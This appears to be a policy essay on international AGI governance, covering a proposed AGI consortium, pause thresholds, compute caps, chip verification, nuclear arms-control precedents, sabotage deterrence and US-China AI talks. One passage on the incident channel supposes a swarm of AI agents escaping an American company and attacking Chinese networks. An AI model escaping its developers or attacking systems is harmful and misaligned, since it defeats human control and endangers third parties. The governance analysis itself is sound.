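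In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other work on such systems and share the benefits among themselves, while companies could keep making AI for narrow purposes. The proposal leaves open how to persuade governments to accept the ban.

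The United States offered something similar for atomic energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or controlled every dangerous stage of the work, from uranium mines to reactors, and America would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted America to destroy the bombs first, and the talks failed. MAGIC would raise the same question of who goes first, since the leading companies would have to hand over their advantage before anyone knew whether the ban would hold.

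| Design | Who builds AGI | Who owns it | Who decides how to use it | Who may still compete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One government, with its companies' staff and chips | That government, perhaps with the companies | Its leaders | Every other country |
| Joint laboratory like CERN | Scientists from the member states | The members together | A council with one vote per member | Companies and non-members |
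| Jointly owned business like Intelsat | The business and its contractors | Members, in proportion to what they invest | Members, with votes weighted by their shares | Non-members, and members within limits |
| MAGIC | The consortium | Its members | Its members | Nobody, if the ban holds |

### Would one project end the race?

Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the case for merging Western efforts in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024). A merger would stop Western companies racing one another, but it might also convince China that it was in a race with the American state. They were unsure whether a merger would protect the technology from theft, because a single project could have better security but would attract more determined spies. They tentatively opposed the idea, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

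In the Armstrong model of safety in a race, a merger could raise or lower safety. The leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity of the team behind, meaning how much that team minds losing to the leader. Suppose dropping every precaution would save ten months, so that a one-month lead counts as 0.1. Suppose also that the leading American company is one month ahead of a domestic rival with an enmity of 0.2, and six months ahead of a Chinese project with an enmity of 1. The domestic rival limits the leader's safety to 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, and the Chinese project limits it to 0.6/1, or 0.6, so the leader chooses 0.5.

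If the two American companies merge, only competition with China still limits safety, which rises to 0.6. But if the merger alarms China into closing the gap to four months, safety falls to 0.4, which is worse than before the merger. A merger helps most when the domestic race is very close and the foreign rival is far behind or reacts little to the merger.

A coalition of democracies would have the same problem on a larger scale. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, a preventive war is especially plausible if the leading country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. Adding members could make such a promise easier to believe, since an American president might need the consent of a dozen governments to break it. But China would find the promise less reassuring if all the members were American allies. Giving China a vote would help, but people who want to keep AGI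 away from authoritarian states would object.

### Agreeing to slow down or stop

States could also leave AGI to separate projects and agree on how fast, or how far, those projects may go. In 2026 MacAskill proposed that governments decide in advance on a threshold that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion. When AI crossed it, the United States would briefly pause frontier development while countries met at a global convention to draft treaties on what came next. Governments could agree to this more easily than to a treaty today, because they could leave the treaty terms for later. But they would then have to negotiate the hardest questions in a very short time, when the prize was most tempting.

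Countries that agree on the need for limits may still want different ones. A limit on the speed of progress keeps the competitors in the same order. If America is nine months ahead and both countries halve their speed, China needs 18 months to reach America's present level. A ceiling on capability removes the lead, because America has to stop there while China catches up. So the leader should prefer a speed limit and the follower a ceiling. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", so China would have to accept both slower progress and second place. It would probably want something in return, such as a share of the benefits or a guarantee that America wouldn't use its lead for military purposes.

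The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks nobody should build superintelligence. Keep the Future Human argues that companies want AGI because it could replace workers one for one, and labour is a large part of the cost in a world economy of about $100 trillion. States want it for power. Both assume that whoever builds AGI will control it, but Aguirre thinks no human institution could reliably control superintelligence. If he is right, a country that agrees to a ban gives up nothing it could have used, but if superintelligence can be controlled, the country gives up new medicines and enormous wealth, and has more reason to cheat.

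Aguirre proposed in 2025 to limit any training run to 10^27 calculations. That November, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, drafted a treaty that would cap training at 10^24 calculations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit and about a twentieth of what GPT-4 probably took. The treaty would also require monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the cap. The treaty would prohibit research that made superintelligence easier to build, but would keep existing AI available.

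Such a low cap leaves a wide safety margin but rules out training many ordinary products. Aguirre's higher cap would have disrupted the industry much less when it was proposed, but better algorithms would make a run of that size dangerous sooner.

### What inspectors could count

AI chips are good to count because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced ones, and a few factories do most of the printing. Inspectors at those factories could record each chip's serial number and track the chip to a data centre. They would also have to find the millions of chips companies have already bought and get access to China's own chip factories.

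Large data centres are hard to hide. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 150 megawatts with their cooling, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can detect the buildings, the heat they give off and the power lines that supply them. A thousand H100s need only about 1.5 megawatts, which would not stand out in an industrial district. Yet in less than two years they could do as much computation as GPT-4's training probably took.

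| What the agreement limits | How others could check it | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of advanced chips | Factory records, serial numbers and visits | Smuggle chips or build a secret factory |
| Large data centres | Satellite images and electricity use | Spread the chips over many small sites |
| What declared chips are doing | Logs and random checks | Disguise training as service to customers |
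| Small experiments | Interviews, whistleblowers and spies | Use a few hundred undeclared chips |
| Better algorithms | The same, and with less success | Keep quiet about them |

Counting chips does not reveal what they are used for. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model it was training. An inspector would pick some fingerprints at random, ask the owner for the records of the training run that produced them, and repeat a small part of the run to check the records. The inspector could do this in a secure room without taking the model away.

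Random checks are much more likely to catch large violations than small ones. If a country secretly uses 1% of its declared computing time for banned training, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If it uses 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%. Inspection has also become harder since Shavit wrote, because much of the training of recent models now consists of letting them attempt problems and rewarding good answers. A chip generating those attempts looks very much like one answering customers' questions.

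Inspectors cannot count ideas for training AI more efficiently. A researcher who finds a way to train the same model with half the computation can describe it in a few pages, and a government can test it on undeclared chips. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might eventually help monitor arms control agreements. But an agreement to delay AGI would have to work before that help was available, and inspectors would need some reason to trust an AI that one of the parties had built.

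### How limits wear out

A fixed limit on computing power gets weaker every year because chips and algorithms improve. The table starts with a dangerous training run that would cost $10 billion today. It is based on Epoch AI's estimate that each year a dollar buys 49% more chip performance, and on the illustrative assumption that each year better algorithms double the effect of each calculation.

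| What keeps improving | Cost after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by 49% a year, and algorithms twofold | $380 million | $43 million | $180,000 |
| Only algorithms, twofold a year | $1.25 billion | $310 million | $10 million |
| Only algorithms, by 20% a year | $5.8 billion | $4 billion | $1.6 billion |

In the top row, a run that only a few companies and governments could afford at first is affordable for a university in five years and for a fairly wealthy person in ten. By then, an agreement between Washington and Beijing alone could not control it. Lowering the permitted amount of computation each year would help for a while, but the clusters that inspectors needed to detect would soon be too small to find.

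The bottom row is closer to what the draft treaty's ban on research is meant to achieve. Such a ban would be very hard to police, but even an imperfect one could delay AGI by decades rather than years. Some of the slowdown might come without a ban, because many improvements in algorithms depend on large experiments that an agreement would already restrict. Still, a limit on computing power can only delay AGI, which would give time for safety research or for building better institutions.

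A joint project handles cheating better than a plain ban does. If nobody is allowed to train advanced AI, a country that secretly does so with 10,000 hidden chips will soon have the most capable system in the world. If a joint project is working openly with a million chips, the same cheater has 1% of its computing power and would need a remarkable discovery to overtake it. The joint project could then go slowly, as long as it stayed ahead of anything a cheater could plausibly build. This is the best argument for MAGIC over a moratorium, though it depends on the members trusting the consortium.

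### Why nuclear inspections worked

The United States and the Soviet Union first succeeded in limiting nuclear weapons where each could check the other's compliance without inspections. In 1963 they could not agree on how many inspections a ban on underground nuclear tests would require, so they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance. In 1972 they froze the number of their long-range missile launchers, counted them by satellite and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

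But the 1972 agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. Both countries fitted several to a missile, and the number of warheads kept rising. A limit on chips alone would have the same gap, since developers could use better algorithms to get more from each chip.

Later treaties gave inspectors much closer access. After the two countries agreed in 1987 to destroy their medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years. The factory still made a permitted missile that partly resembled a banned one, so the inspectors could scan containers as they left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same job at a factory in Utah. Under the New START treaty of 2010, each side gave its missiles unique identification numbers, reported their movements and accepted up to 18 inspections a year. The equivalent for AI would be numbered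 chips, reports of where they went and short-notice visits to data centres.

These inspections worked partly because each country kept enough weapons to make small-scale cheating pointless. They were also better at checking declared sites than at finding secret ones. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had secretly pursued a nuclear weapon, partly in buildings at a site the International Atomic Energy Agency had been visiting. The agency then asked countries to accept wider inspections, and many agreed. An AI agreement would likewise need to give inspectors some right to visit undeclared sites.

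Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they think inspections have worked when a forbidden activity was easy to tell apart from civilian ones and played little part in the economy. They expect a project to build superintelligence to meet both conditions. A secret government project would meet them, but today's developers fit them poorly because they train new models and serve paying customers with the same kinds of chips, often in the same buildings. Governments could bring the industry closer to meeting these conditions by requiring developers to do research and serve customers in separate data centres.

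Inspection also exposes secrets. An inspector who can tell whether a training run is legal may learn how it works, and a map of every large data centre could be used to choose targets for an attack. Nuclear inspectors reduced a similar problem by agreeing precisely on what they could look at and measure. Shavit's fingerprints serve the same purpose because they can prove which model a chip was training without revealing the model.

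### Threatening sabotage

States that don't trust inspections might rely on threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that any state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A rival would start with covert interference and bomb data centres only as a last resort. The paper recommends making these steps clear in advance and building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

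The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two threats work differently. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and hopes never to do so. Under MAIM, a state has to strike before its rival has attacked anyone, based on a guess about what the rival's AI will soon be able to do. It also has to believe that a nuclear-armed rival won't retaliate.

Nuclear stability also depended on weapons that could survive an attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a 1990 statement in which the American and Soviet presidents gave priority to "highly survivable systems". MAIM requires the opposite, because the threat fails once data centres are safe from sabotage. Each country would therefore have to leave its most valuable AI projects exposed, despite strong reasons to bury or disperse them. The superpowers accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, but they needed a treaty limiting their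 missile defences to do it, and the United States left that treaty in 2002.

The threat also has to come at the right moment. Suppose a project becomes alarming at one level of capability and can protect itself at eight times that level. Rivals have three years to notice, argue and act if capability doubles every year, but only three months if it doubles every month. With so little time, a government that isn't sure what it is seeing may strike too early for fear of missing its chance. Sabotage may also fail to stop the project, since bombs destroy chips but not algorithms, and a copy of the model may be stored elsewhere.

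Sabotage makes more sense as a last resort for enforcing an agreement than as a replacement for one. A treaty would define the forbidden activity, and inspectors would provide evidence that a state could show to others before acting. The treaty would also allow milder penalties, such as cutting off the supply of chips. Without an agreement, each government would choose its own red line, and its rivals would have to guess what it was.

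### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they stalled. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, after Trump visited Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The American government did not at first confirm this, as the think tank CSIS noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

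Both governments announced the dialogue in September, during Xi's state visit to Washington. In *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of outcomes, includes the same commitments but calls the technology AI. Trump also uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, so the dialogue is not specifically about AI that outperforms people. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

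If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, a quick call over the channel could stop China from treating the attack as an act of war. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. But the White House did not define what counts as an incident, and a government may hesitate to report one that embarrasses a leading company or reveals what its AI can do.

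Some reports, including ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), compared the channel to the nuclear hotline. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up that hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. It limited no weapons, but the two governments signed the partial test ban less than two months later. Amodei welcomed the new channel in November. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was already trying to stop it from leading any further. Stan quotes him as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", a position that would exclude most of the joint projects and treaties above.

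In July, two policy analysts had argued for modest talks on practical grounds. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended that the two countries exchange technical advice on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, with senior officials and technical experts in each delegation. The talks would leave out export controls and anything resembling arms control. They wouldn't slow AI development, but they could produce shared methods for testing models, which governments would need before they could agree that an AI had crossed a threshold.

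Progress since September has been limited. On 11 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he still hoped to build a channel with China for risk warnings and to exchange standards for testing models, ifeng reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen eight days later. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation. The report did not mention the incident channel.

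The most specific result was about weapons. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, and it addresses a real danger. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions, and think that automation might tempt weaker countries that are losing ground. But neither government has explained how the new understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It would also be very hard to verify, because an outsider can't see whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a computer's recommendation.

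Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that this had nothing to do with the military agreement. He is right about that agreement, which covers who gives the order to attack, but a limit on AI development would restrict the competition between the two countries. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are expected to discuss tariffs.
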